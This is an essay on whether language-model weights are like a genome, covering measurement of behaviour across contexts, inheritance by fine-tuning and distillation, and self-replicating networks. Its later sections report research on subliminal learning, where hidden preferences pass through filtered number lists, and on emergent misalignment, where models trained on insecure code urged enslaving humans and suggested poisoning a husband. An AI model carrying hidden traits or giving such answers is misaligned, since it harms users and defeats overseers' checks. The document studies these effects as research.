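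*DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, found that the model accounted for two-thirds of the variation on tests of language understanding. On another group of tests, the interaction between model and test accounted for the largest share, 46 percent, so a model that did well on one test might do poorly on another. The interaction between model and language accounted for 7 to 9 percent in both groups, close to the 10 percent that Agora-12's figures imply. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Agora-12 measured survival and *DEPART* measured test scores. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of reasoning tests, differences between repeated runs accounted for about 1 percent of the variation.

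None of these figures apply to a single case. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes wide agreement that it makes no sense to divide credit for one organism's trait between its genes and its environment. Likewise, if a chatbot gives a customer a bad reply, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the reply came from the prompt. The company can still ask whether another model or another prompt would have prevented it, and the answer to both questions may be yes.

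The biologist Peter Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring statistical effects with measurable factors. Learning that plant varieties differ across locations doesn't show what in the plants or the soil is responsible. In Agora-12, "model" and "language" are labels like "variety" and "location". "Mistral", for example, covers the weights, their number, the tokenizer and the training text, and a large F for the model doesn't show which of these matters.

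### Whether an empty prompt is neutral

Lewontin's argument also applies to Jeong's claim that a model's genotype shows "under neutral conditions". If the effect of a genotype depends on which environments are sampled, measuring it in one special environment would avoid the problem only if that environment were really neutral.

*M-CARE* treats the condition without strategic instructions as neutral and describes Haiku's behavior there as "pure Core behavior", but the prompt still contained the rules of a game, the points on offer and a request for a move. Describing the same payoffs as a business partnership or a war might have changed how often Haiku cooperated.

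Running every model without a prompt doesn't give them equivalent contexts. The software for some models inserts a default system prompt when the user supplies none. Even without a system prompt, the model still receives the user's message, with its particular wording and the markers around it. If those are removed too, a model trained only to continue text will start some document at random, and a chat model will be in a situation its training may hardly have covered. *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* holds that a norm of reaction is adaptive only within a limited range of environments. A missing system prompt may lie outside that range for one model and inside it for another, because some developers train on many conversations without a system prompt and others on few.

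M-CARE includes a case in which Llama showed a categorically different behavioral profile in Korean than in English. A tester has to write to the model in some language, and English, though the usual choice, is no more neutral than any other.

Researchers can average over many contexts instead of picking one, but the result depends on how they weight the contexts, as the table of invented models shows. *Diversity and its causes* lists three options: weighting every environment equally, choosing weights that suit the researcher's interests, or weighting environments as the population actually encounters them. For a chatbot, a company's usage records could supply the third set of weights, but these would go out of date if its customers changed.

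An empty prompt is still a useful context, because it is easy to specify and many people use models that way. Researchers should report results from it as the model's behavior without a system prompt, not as its genotype.

### Measuring a norm of reaction

Measuring the curve itself requires testing every model in every context. Testers should record the exact version of each model and run all of them through the same software, so that no model gets extra text. It also helps if the contexts vary in steps along a measurable scale. For instance, a tester could offer an agent a reward for misreporting a result and raise the reward in ten steps from zero. The results then form a curve with a slope, unlike results from a list of personas such as "citizen" and "merchant".

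Each step needs several wordings, because a model may react to a phrase that has nothing to do with the reward. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test questions, wordings and repeated runs as random samples, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. The wordings have to keep the same task, answer format and scoring, or they measure different things.

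Repeating one wording many times is no substitute. Suppose that honest reports vary by 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) from wording to wording, and by 20 from run to run. The uncertainty of the average is then

standard error = √(10² / number of wordings + 20² / total number of runs)

With 300 runs in total, it is about 10 points if every run uses the same wording and about 2.2 points if there are 30 wordings with 10 runs each.

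*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses numbers like these to study how models answer questions about culture. It asks each question with 10 random seeds to measure sampling noise and in 30 wordings to measure sensitivity to the prompt, then compares both with the spread between models. When a model refuses to answer, the study records the noise as undefined. Recording it as zero could make a model that refuses every question look perfectly canalized.

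Testing four models at 11 levels of reward, with 300 runs for each combination, takes 13,200 conversations, which is practical if they are short. It is much harder with agents that work for weeks. Many agents may also share one simulated world. If twelve agents trade with one another and a shortage kills half of them, the twelve outcomes aren't independent, so the whole world has to count as one run.

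Jeong's withdrawn findings show why researchers should state their predictions before the final runs. Researchers can also hold out some contexts, predict each model's behavior there from its measured curve, and then check the predictions. If a curve predicts behavior correctly between the tested levels of reward but fails above the highest one, the tester can claim only that it holds within the tested range.

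Finally, researchers should report the results and their spread for each combination of model and context, not only shares of variance. A hospital and a games company could then weight the same results by the contexts they expect, and might reasonably choose different models.

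## What one model inherits from another

Whichever model the hospital picks, it probably takes something from older models, as most new models do. This could be their weights, their output or the text they trained on. This matters for the analogy because a genome is also what parents pass to their offspring. Animals inherit more than genes, and models can likewise inherit in several ways.

| Route | What the new model receives | Why it differs from the old one |
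|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | Every weight, exactly | It doesn't |
| Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) | The old weights as a starting point | New training examples |
| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Text or probabilities the old model produced | Gaps in that material, and often different starting weights |
| Retraining | The original code and data | Different random starting weights, or a different order of data |

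### Copying and fine-tuning

A copied weight file runs the same model, so copying alone can't lead to evolution, which needs differences that offspring inherit.

In fine-tuning the parent's weights may survive intact inside the child. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each matrix of the parent's weights and trains a small correction:

new matrix = old matrix + (α / *r*) × *B* × *A*

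*B* and *A* are two narrow matrices, *r* is their width, called the rank, and α scales the correction. An old matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction to it holds 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many.

A small correction to a model's weights can still have large effects. *LLM DNA* measured how far a model moves from its parent by training all the weights of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on between 10 and 10,000 math problems. On the paper's scale, the child was 0.69 from its parent after ten problems and 0.80 after 10,000. The paper concludes that fine-tuning changes local traits and leaves inherited behavior largely intact. But ten problems can hardly have taught the model much math, so the measure may mostly reflect small changes in how it words its answers.

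### A text as the genome

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze of Dalarna University tested both candidates for an AI genome on networks far smaller than any chatbot. In one arrangement, the genome is a text containing the instructions for training a new network, which learns to reproduce that text. The new network does not inherit the parent's trained weights, so training plays the role that development plays in an organism.

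Mutations here are mistakes in copying the text. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring texts were exact copies. The other 17 had errors, and none of them could produce a working network, because nearly any change breaks a program. To find out whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added lines that the computer ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in such a line became "evs." All 20 of its children had the same error, and so did all 20 children of one of those children.

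Selection also made copying more accurate. In a population of 100 networks, about 5.5 percent of offspring were exact copies at first. After 16 generations, 92 percent were, and all 88 networks that could still reproduce carried the same two mutations. An earlier population, in which the fastest replicators became parents, died out in generation 18 because a mutant that barely trained its network had taken over, and its offspring couldn't reproduce.

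One lineage also carried a table of moves for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze kept the best player among the offspring at each step, and the lineage went from chance level to a perfect score in 107 steps. Content that selection did not act on decayed. In another lineage, which carried 100 facts, 26 of the lines holding them had mutated after 300 steps, and the network answered 84 of the questions correctly.

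A network can also reproduce a text without being able to use it. One trained only to reproduce its genome copied all 100 lines but answered none of the questions. It needed extra training on the questions to answer them.

This arrangement follows the view that the training procedure is the genome. At least for these networks, the child also inherits the training data, because the same text is both the instructions and the data.

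### The weights as the genome

In the reverse arrangement, the child inherits its parent's weights, with random changes to a few of them. The text the weights produce is now the phenotype. It contains the moves for the block game and the program that copies the weights. An error in producing the text can harm a network or its child, but the error isn't inherited.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The first networks handled 50 percent of the game's 80 trials correctly. The networks that could still reproduce improved to only 57 to 60 percent on average and then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out and 12 stopped mutating.

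Each network had 10,761 weights. At the highest mutation rate, one weight in 10,000 changed, so a child had about 1.1 changed weights on average. At the lowest rate, three in a million changed, and about 97 children in 100 were identical to their parents. Populations at the high rate varied widely, but most of the variation was harmful. The copying program and its supporting code made up about 70 percent of the text, so a mutation that altered the text usually damaged the program. Harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

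In the 12 populations that stopped mutating, a change in the weights had disabled the instruction that makes mutations. Losing that instruction is an advantage in the short run. Suppose that mutations ruin one child in ten. A family that stops mutating then leaves 11 percent more working children per generation than an otherwise equal family that still mutates, and after 50 generations it outnumbers that family by about 190 to one. But its members are stuck with the game moves they already have. Hintze barred exact copies from reproducing in 80 further populations, and all of them died out.

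These failures are weaker evidence against treating the weights as a genome than they seem. In the lineage that mastered the game, the genome was text, and the network learned to vary the game moves while keeping the rest of the text nearly constant. Random changes to weights affect both the moves and the copying program. Hintze attributes the difference in results to this, but leaves open whether someone could design a weight-copying network that avoids the problem. The two experiments also used different kinds of selection.

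So weights can serve as a genome in the basic sense that offspring inherit them, including any changes. But mutating them blindly worked poorly. Developers who fine-tune a model don't change its weights blindly, so we can't infer much from this result about how models usually descend from one another.

### Teaching a child model

A real language model knows far more than any short text could hold. To see how much of this a parent can pass on by teaching, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights. A child with random starting weights learned to match the parent's next-token probabilities on text the parent had written. He scored the child by how much of the parent's margin over guessing it reached:

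recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

If a parent scores 65 percent on a four-choice test, where chance is 25 percent, and its child scores 38, the child has recovered about one-third of the parent's margin over chance. The child recovered roughly that much on seven benchmarks after 2 billion tokens. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41 percent, but a rising straight line fits the data equally well, so it isn't clear whether more teaching would close the gap.

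The child lost some of its parent's knowledge, but it kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about. It agreed with its parent least on text unlike what the parent tends to generate. The child was trained directly on the genome text and retained it almost exactly.

### Preferences that travel in numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and their work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In a typical experiment, a system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes anything other than numbers. A "student" that starts from the same weights as the teacher trains on these lists without seeing the prompt. The student then names owls as its favorite animal more often than it did before training.

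An independent team, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), repeated the result in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. When they used politicians instead of animals, a Qwen2.5 student named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt, named him in about 0.06 percent. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. A classifier did barely better than guessing at telling a teacher's number lists from the control lists.

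A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a preference can travel this way. Suppose its answer to a number task is *a* + *b*, its liking for owls is *b*, and both weights start at 1. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *b* to 2, so its answer becomes 3. Two students then learn to answer 3, and each training step changes *a* and *b* by equal amounts.

| Student | Starting weights (*a*, *b*) | Weights after learning to answer 3 | Liking for owls |
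|---|---|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | rises from 1 to 1.5 |
| Different start | 4, 1 | 3, 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |

Both students end up giving exactly the teacher's answer, but only the one that shares the teacher's starting weights moves toward the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues gave a general argument of this kind that holds under certain conditions.

In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights never changed, because its preference came from a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a link between the two cases. The prompt works mainly through one direction, much like a persona vector, in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student.

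A student model inherits traits less exactly than an organism inherits genes. It may pick up traits related to its teacher's, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait sometimes comes through more strongly than the original. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained on numbers alone came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher had been told to hate the thing, so the change in how students represented images reflected the topic and not the teacher's attitude toward it. Students of those teachers rarely named the thing as a favorite.

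The inherited preference also depends on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen's usual system prompt while training a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. At the most effective LoRA rank, 50 percent of the student's answers mentioned wolves with that prompt and 13 percent did with no prompt, compared with 9 percent before training. Plotted as a norm of reaction, the preference would spike at one context, so a tester who used a different system prompt might miss it.

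### Whether teacher and student must be related

The claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student have to share their starting weights now looks wrong in its strict form. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small Pythia models that differ in only one or two respects. Some had the same starting weights but read the training text in a different order, while others read it in the same order from different starting weights. The comparison required new training, because the published models that were supposed to differ in starting weights did not.

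The table counts a student as a success if it named the teacher's animal with higher probability than any control student did. The last column covers only successes, so it overstates the typical effect.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs that succeeded | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
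| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four shares are above chance. The drop from the first row to the third shows how far retraining falls short of copying. A model retrained on the same text in the same order, but from new starting weights, picks up the original's hidden preferences almost as poorly as an unrelated model does.

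Shared starting weights helped less in another model family, OLMo. The median rise was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model, 2.1 when they shared only starting weights, and 3.4 when they shared only training text. When students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of sampled numbers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that were the same model as the teacher.

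Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. Each setting had one training run.

Nief and colleagues think the transfer effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, since it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The effect is therefore not only a by-product of LoRA, but it does depend heavily on training settings.

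Sending and receiving are also separate abilities. Partway through its own training, a Pythia model could be good at passing on a preference and poor at picking one up. Across versions saved at different points, Tang and colleagues could predict most of the variation with

transfer ≈ teacher's strength as a sender × student's strength as a receiver

with a correction for how close the two versions were. A preference thus isn't simply in the numbers, in the way people imagine a trait to be in a gene. The same list can carry a strong preference to one reader and almost none to another, which is what a developmental systems theorist would expect.

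### Family trees

Biologists infer family relations from DNA, and some researchers have borrowed their methods for language models. The resulting family trees agree fairly well with the models' known histories, but none of the researchers compared weights.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treat each context as a gene, each possible next token as a version of that gene, and each model as a population. Two models are similar if they tend to continue the same contexts in the same way:

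similarity = Σ *P₁P₂* / √(Σ *P₁*² × Σ *P₂*²)

*P₁* and *P₂* are the probabilities the two models give to a token, and the sums run over all tokens and contexts. If one model continues a sentence with "tea" 80 percent of the time and "coffee" 20 percent, and another uses them 60 and 40 percent of the time, their similarity on that context is 0.94. Yax and colleagues used 128 contexts with 32 samples each to correctly reconstruct how five models in the Mistral family descended from one another. But in the genome analogy a context is an environment, so the method compares phenotypes, as *LLM DNA* does.

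*LLM DNA* compares models by the meaning of their answers to 600 prompts. The evaluation used 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs. Given one pair of each kind, the method ranked the related pair higher about 99 percent of the time, against 79 percent for PhyloLM. However, random pairs are easy to reject, and the test set had only about 33 pairs. The method did about as well when the prompts were strings of random words, so it doesn't depend on a particular choice of questions.

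Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Their measure of "genetic similarity" compares the descriptions that accompany the models rather than the weights. These descriptions list the license, language and task, among other things, and a license is not part of a model's weights.

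Their most interesting result is that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If mutations were random, siblings would resemble each other less than they resemble the parent. Suppose each child independently changes its license with probability 0.15, about the rate they found. A child then matches its parent 85 percent of the time. Two siblings both keep the parent's license 0.85² = 72 percent of the time. Even if siblings that both changed always picked the same new license, they would match only 74.5 percent of the time.

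For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, their changes must tend in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues found that licenses tended to shift from restrictive to permissive, and language support from many languages to English. They suggest that market demand and developers' habits explain these trends. Automatically generated descriptions may also contribute, since about 30 percent of descendants' documentation mentions automatic generation.

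### Darwin or Lamarck

Biologists associate the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck with the idea that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. This mostly doesn't happen in animals, because the changes learning makes to a brain don't reach the DNA in eggs and sperm. As most biologists now understand Darwin's theory, variation arises regardless of what would be useful, and natural selection makes the useful variants more common.

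Fine-tuning is Lamarckian whether we compare the weights to a genome or to a brain. If they are a genome, training rewrites it and the child model inherits the new version, and if they are a brain, the child starts with what its parent learned. Training also directs the changes toward a goal that somebody chose.

Distillation passes on acquired traits without copying weights, so it is more like teaching than genetic inheritance. In the owl experiment, the teacher model's fondness for owls came from a prompt, but the student acquired it as a lasting trait, trained into its weights.

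Retraining from the original code and data is the route closest to ordinary biological inheritance, because it passes on nothing that a model acquired later. Hintze's text genomes are the clearest Darwinian case, because they combine random errors, inheritance and selection without transferring trained weights.

Selection can still act on Lamarckian variation because developers choose which models to build on, much as breeders choose which animals to breed, so some lines spread and others end. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, one of IBM's Granite models had 18 direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

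For this reason Hintze may separate Lamarckian from Darwinian evolution too sharply. He says that a model that copied its weights and fine-tuned the copy would be engaged in "Lamarckian self-modification", and so would not count as alive under a definition that requires Darwinian evolution. But the requirements he lists for Darwinian evolution are reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success, and successive generations of such models could meet all three, though nobody has tested this.

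A single conversation does not change the weights, which Jeong counts in favor of the genome view. But if the developer trains the next version on a record of that conversation, what the instance learned can enter the weights that every later instance receives.

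## How directly genomes and weights determine behavior

A developer who trains a model on old conversations changes the weights that every later instance uses. How much this determines the instances' behavior depends on what happens between the weights and a reply. Far less happens between weights and a reply than between a genome and an animal's behavior.

### From DNA to an animal that learns

A cell copies a gene into RNA and reads the RNA three letters at a time to build a protein. This step works almost like a lookup table, so Mitchell and Cheney accept the word "blueprint" for a gene's relation to its protein, but not for a genome's relation to an organism.

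Other steps depend on the state of the cell. The DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* encodes a rule that it makes its enzymes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. The activity of most genes varies by degrees and fluctuates at random, rather than switching fully on or off like this.

In an animal, the fertilized egg starts with proteins from the mother and with DNA packed so that some sites are open and others closed. As the egg divides, signals between cells activate different genes in different places. Tissues fold and stretch under physical forces that the DNA doesn't encode. Neurons grow and connect, and the brain then learns, often for years, before it produces most of the behavior people want to explain.

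A language model's weights shape its behavior directly, with no stage of growth in between. The software uses them to run the context through layers of arithmetic, then samples a token.

### A complete norm of reaction

Suppose someone has a model's weights, its architecture (including the tokenizer) and its sampling rule, which says how the software picks a token from the scores. These fix the probability of any reply to any context:

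P(reply) = P(token 1 given the context) × P(token 2 given the context and token 1) × …

With the poison-control prompt, the reply about mushrooms opened with "Please" 87 percent of the time. If "don't" follows "Please" with probability 0.6, the reply opens with "Please don't" about 52 percent of the time. That probability is the same whether or not anyone types the prompt.

The weights, architecture and sampling rule together specify a model's complete norm of reaction. Cooper and Zubek had three points on the curve for each line of rats, but a tester can find any point on a model's curve by running the model in the corresponding context.

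A genome alone does not determine a norm of reaction. DNA leads to an animal only inside a cell that can use it, through development that depends on temperature, food and the order of events. An experimenter who describes the norm of reaction of a rat genotype is therefore assuming a normal rat egg and a normal womb, among other things.

Weights determine what an AI would do in each context, but not which contexts it will encounter, so they leave open which behavior will occur. A genome also leaves open what the organism would do in each context.

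Weights alone don't determine behavior, as a developmental systems theorist could point out, because a file of numbers needs software to run it. The claim therefore has to include the architecture and the sampling rule. These are short, people have written them down, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas nobody can write down a complete description of a fertilized egg. The egg is also partly a product of the mother's genes, and the embryo changes its own machinery for reading DNA as it grows. Mitchell and Cheney write that developing animals "have to build their own decoders along the way".

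This difference counts against matching weights to genomes. Having a complete norm of reaction isn't enough to make the match, since even a thermostat has one. The closest biological match is probably a grown nervous system in a particular state, which responds to each possible stimulus with some probability. That match is loose too, because a stimulus changes the nervous system but a prompt doesn't change the weights.

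### Sampling, rounding and tools

Random sampling is consistent with the claim that everything is fixed, because the weights fix a set of probabilities, and a norm of reaction can consist of probabilities. Biologists also need norms of this kind, but they have to estimate the spread from many animals, whereas a model's software computes the probabilities before each draw.

The description has to include the sampling rule. Most software for sampling from a model has a setting called temperature, which divides every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the poison-control scores of 4, 2 and 0 gave "Please", "Sure" and "Arr" probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent. At 0.5 they give 98, 2 and 0.03 percent, and at 2 they give 67, 24 and 9 percent. An operator who raises the temperature therefore changes the norm of reaction without changing the weights.

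Hardware makes a smaller difference. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. Two kinds of chip may split up the same multiplication differently and get probabilities that differ in the last digits. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied and the software always takes the likelier one, the chips can pick different tokens, and the replies then diverge. The weights and architecture define an exact function, and each machine computes a close approximation to it.

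Tool use is a more serious limit on how far weights determine behavior. Suppose an agent is told to buy a train ticket if the price is reasonable, and it looks up the price on a website. The weights fix the probability that the agent buys at any given price, but they don't affect what the railway charges. Predicting whether the agent will buy a ticket on Tuesday therefore requires knowing about the railway as well as the model.

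The function therefore covers every possible context, but not every situation in the world. This gap widens the longer an agent works, because each result affects its next action, which in turn affects the next result. If the agent also keeps memory files, its history resembles an organism's development. Predicting an agent's behavior over months may be nearly as hard as predicting an animal's, even though each step is an exact calculation.

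### Direct and indirect encoding

"Directly" can also describe how a code relates to the thing it encodes. A direct encoding, such as a blueprint, describes the result itself, while an indirect encoding gives rules for building it. For a picture of a red disk on a white square of a million pixels, a direct encoding would list a million colors, while an indirect one could be the instruction "draw a red disk of radius 40 in the middle".

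The indirect version is shorter, and a small change to it can affect many more pixels. Changing one entry in the list changes one pixel, but changing the radius from 40 to 50 changes about 2,800.

A language model's weights encode its network directly, since each number is the strength of one connection. They encode its replies indirectly, because no weight stands for a reply. A genome encodes even the network indirectly, through rules for wiring it, except perhaps in very small animals. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives two examples of how effective these rules can be: newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and mice react to looming shapes.

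### Networks squeezed through a genome

Zador had argued that a genome is too small to list a brain's connections. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (preprint 2021, journal version 2024), he and his colleagues tested how much ability a short set of wiring rules can encode.

The study used a "phenotype network" to do a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits, and a much smaller "genomic network" to hold the wiring rules. Every neuron in the phenotype network has a binary label, which is ten bits long for the digit task. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all of the phenotype network's weights.

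The researchers trained the phenotype network briefly, then trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the genomic network's imperfect copy as the phenotype network's new starting point and repeated the cycle 500 times. The table shows the phenotype network's accuracy with weights taken directly from the genomic network, before any further training. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

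| Task | Weights in the phenotype network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the most compressed case, the genomic network used 613 parameters to generate more than 600,000 weights. Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task reduced the score to chance, so the genomic network had captured the arrangement of the weights and not only their general size.

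The compressed networks started ahead but didn't learn faster. How much they helped on a new task depended on the task they came from. Rules from the digit network didn't help with recognizing clothes and slightly slowed learning. Rules from the photograph network helped with recognizing house numbers as much as copying all of its weights did, while taking up 92 times less space.

The journal version of *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* adds tasks with rewards. On the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million weights kept nearly all its ability at about 3,500-fold compression. The network controlling a simulated cheetah could be compressed only 4.9-fold in the main test. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to earn its reward by tumbling or sliding on its back, but with compression it learned only ordinary running, apparently because the short code had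 no room for the odder movements. This running also adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

The networks are small, and the method isn't a model of evolution. It uses gradients in both loops, and what the phenotype network learns feeds back into the genome, which the researchers call biologically unrealistic.

These researchers call the trained weights the phenotype and the short code that generates them the genome. Their result also shows that indirect encoding doesn't by itself prevent a genome from fixing a norm of reaction. The 613 numbers, together with the labels and the software, determine every weight, and so every answer the network would give, because the software decodes them the same way each time. The researchers note that the rules of real development are often partly random.

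### Sizes

The sizes of genomes, models and brains fit this picture. The human genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits would roughly fill an old compact disc, according to *Lost in translation*, which also gives a common estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain. That estimate counts one bit for each synapse, or connection between neurons. The largest openly released language models have about a trillion weights, commonly stored at 16 bits each.

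| | Contents | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion letters at 2 bits | 750 megabytes |
| Model with a trillion weights | 10¹² numbers at 16 bits | 2 terabytes |
| Human brain | about 10¹⁴ synapses at 1 bit | 12.5 terabytes |

The model is about 2,700 times the size of the genome and about one-sixth the size of the brain. The brain figure is almost certainly too low. *Lost in translation* calls one bit per synapse implausible, and the bottleneck researchers estimate that just recording which neurons connect in the human cortex would take about 260 terabytes.

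Storage size is only a rough measure of information, because parts of the genome may do nothing and developers can often store weights in fewer digits. But no plausible correction would close a thousandfold gap. Like a brain's synapses and unlike a genome, a model's weights record every connection, which is why they take up so much space.

### DNA as compressed variables

Mitchell and Cheney's replacement for the blueprint also comes from machine learning. They propose that the genome encodes a generative model of the organism, meaning a model that can produce new examples of a type, and they compare it to a network called a variational autoencoder. This proposal is easy to mistake for the view that weights are a genome.

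An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder passes a picture, say of a horse, through layers with fewer and fewer units, until only a short list of numbers, called latent variables, remains. The decoder turns this list back into a picture. Training adjusts both halves to make the result resemble the original. Because the list is too short to record every pixel, it comes to hold general features of horses. A variational autoencoder stores a range of likely values for each variable, so decoding twice gives two slightly different pictures.

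In Mitchell and Cheney's scheme, evolution is the encoder, the DNA holds the latent variables, and development is the decoder. Evolution works through differences in reproduction, without comparing animals with a target, and these differences leave in the DNA a compressed record of what has succeeded. Development then expands the record into a new individual.

The scheme explains several things that the blueprint analogy doesn't. Genetically identical animals differ because decoding is noisy. Many mutations do little harm because a decoder that works despite noise also works despite small errors in the code. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley. In his picture, the genes are pegs under the landscape, and ropes tied to them pull the surface into shape, with many genes pulling at each point. Mitchell and Cheney write that "in a sense, the genes define where the system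 *can't* go."

They also describe the genome as a network whose nodes are genes and whose weights are the strengths with which regulatory molecules bind to their targets. These weights differ from a language model's, and the latent variables differ even more. Suppose a decoder has 10 million weights and turns lists of 100 latent variables into faces. Each face has its own list, but the weights are the same for every face. DNA corresponds to the list, and the embryo's cells correspond to the decoder. A language model's weights are like the decoder's weights, since they process whatever the model receives.

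The comparison also fits an embryo less neatly than a computer, because DNA helps build the cells that decode it. Mitchell and Cheney leave open how evolution assigns credit to particular variants and what the genome's "data format" is.

According to Trinity College Dublin's *Unlocking nature's code* (2025), the proposal appeared in the journal *Trends in Genetics*, and Cheney hopes it will let biologists study open questions in a computational model that is easier to experiment on. That would be its main advantage over the recipe metaphor, which can't be tested by experiment.

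*Using Claude for science communication* (Nerlich, 2024) considers how well the proposal works as a metaphor for the public. Metaphors usually explain the unfamiliar through the familiar, and most people know recipes but not autoencoders. Nerlich discussed this with Claude, which suggested substitutes such as a zip file. A zip file conveys compression but not variation, because it restores the original exactly.

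Nerlich also reports that a friend, who isn't an expert in machine learning, doubted that genes are a compressed version of anything, since they contain much redundancy and waste. But a text can repeat itself and still be far too short to describe an animal cell by cell. The friend also pointed out that a blueprint is a metaphor for the genome, while an autoencoder is a metaphor for evolution and development. "The weights are the genome" is a claim about two objects, so the successes of Mitchell and Cheney's comparison, which is mostly about processes, aren't evidence for it.

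### Small changes with wide effects

Genomes and weights are much alike in how their effects overlap. Most genetic variants affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy, and most traits depend on thousands of variants. Similarly, all of an AI's replies depend on the same weights, so training aimed at one kind of request can change the replies to others.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data identified the code as unsafe. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its answers also included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion of antifreeze muffins for someone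 who was tired of her husband.

The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. The original model almost never did. Owain Evans, who leads the group, stressed that the same model gives a pleasant answer in one sample and a malicious one in the next. The training had made malicious answers more likely in many contexts at once.

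*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. So neither training on code nor the flaws in it seemed to be enough to cause the effect.

Other researchers have produced the effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used risky financial advice, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three kinds of bad advice. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) used non-malicious data, including statements of unpopular taste. These rates come from different models and questions, so they show a range but can't be ranked against each other.

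| Training data | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 40.7% | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* |
| Bad financial advice | 34.5% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Bad sports advice | 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
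| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 5.9% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Scatological preferences | 4.5% | Gupta and colleagues |

The same data can also have very different effects on different models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, using questions outside the subject of the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

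shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

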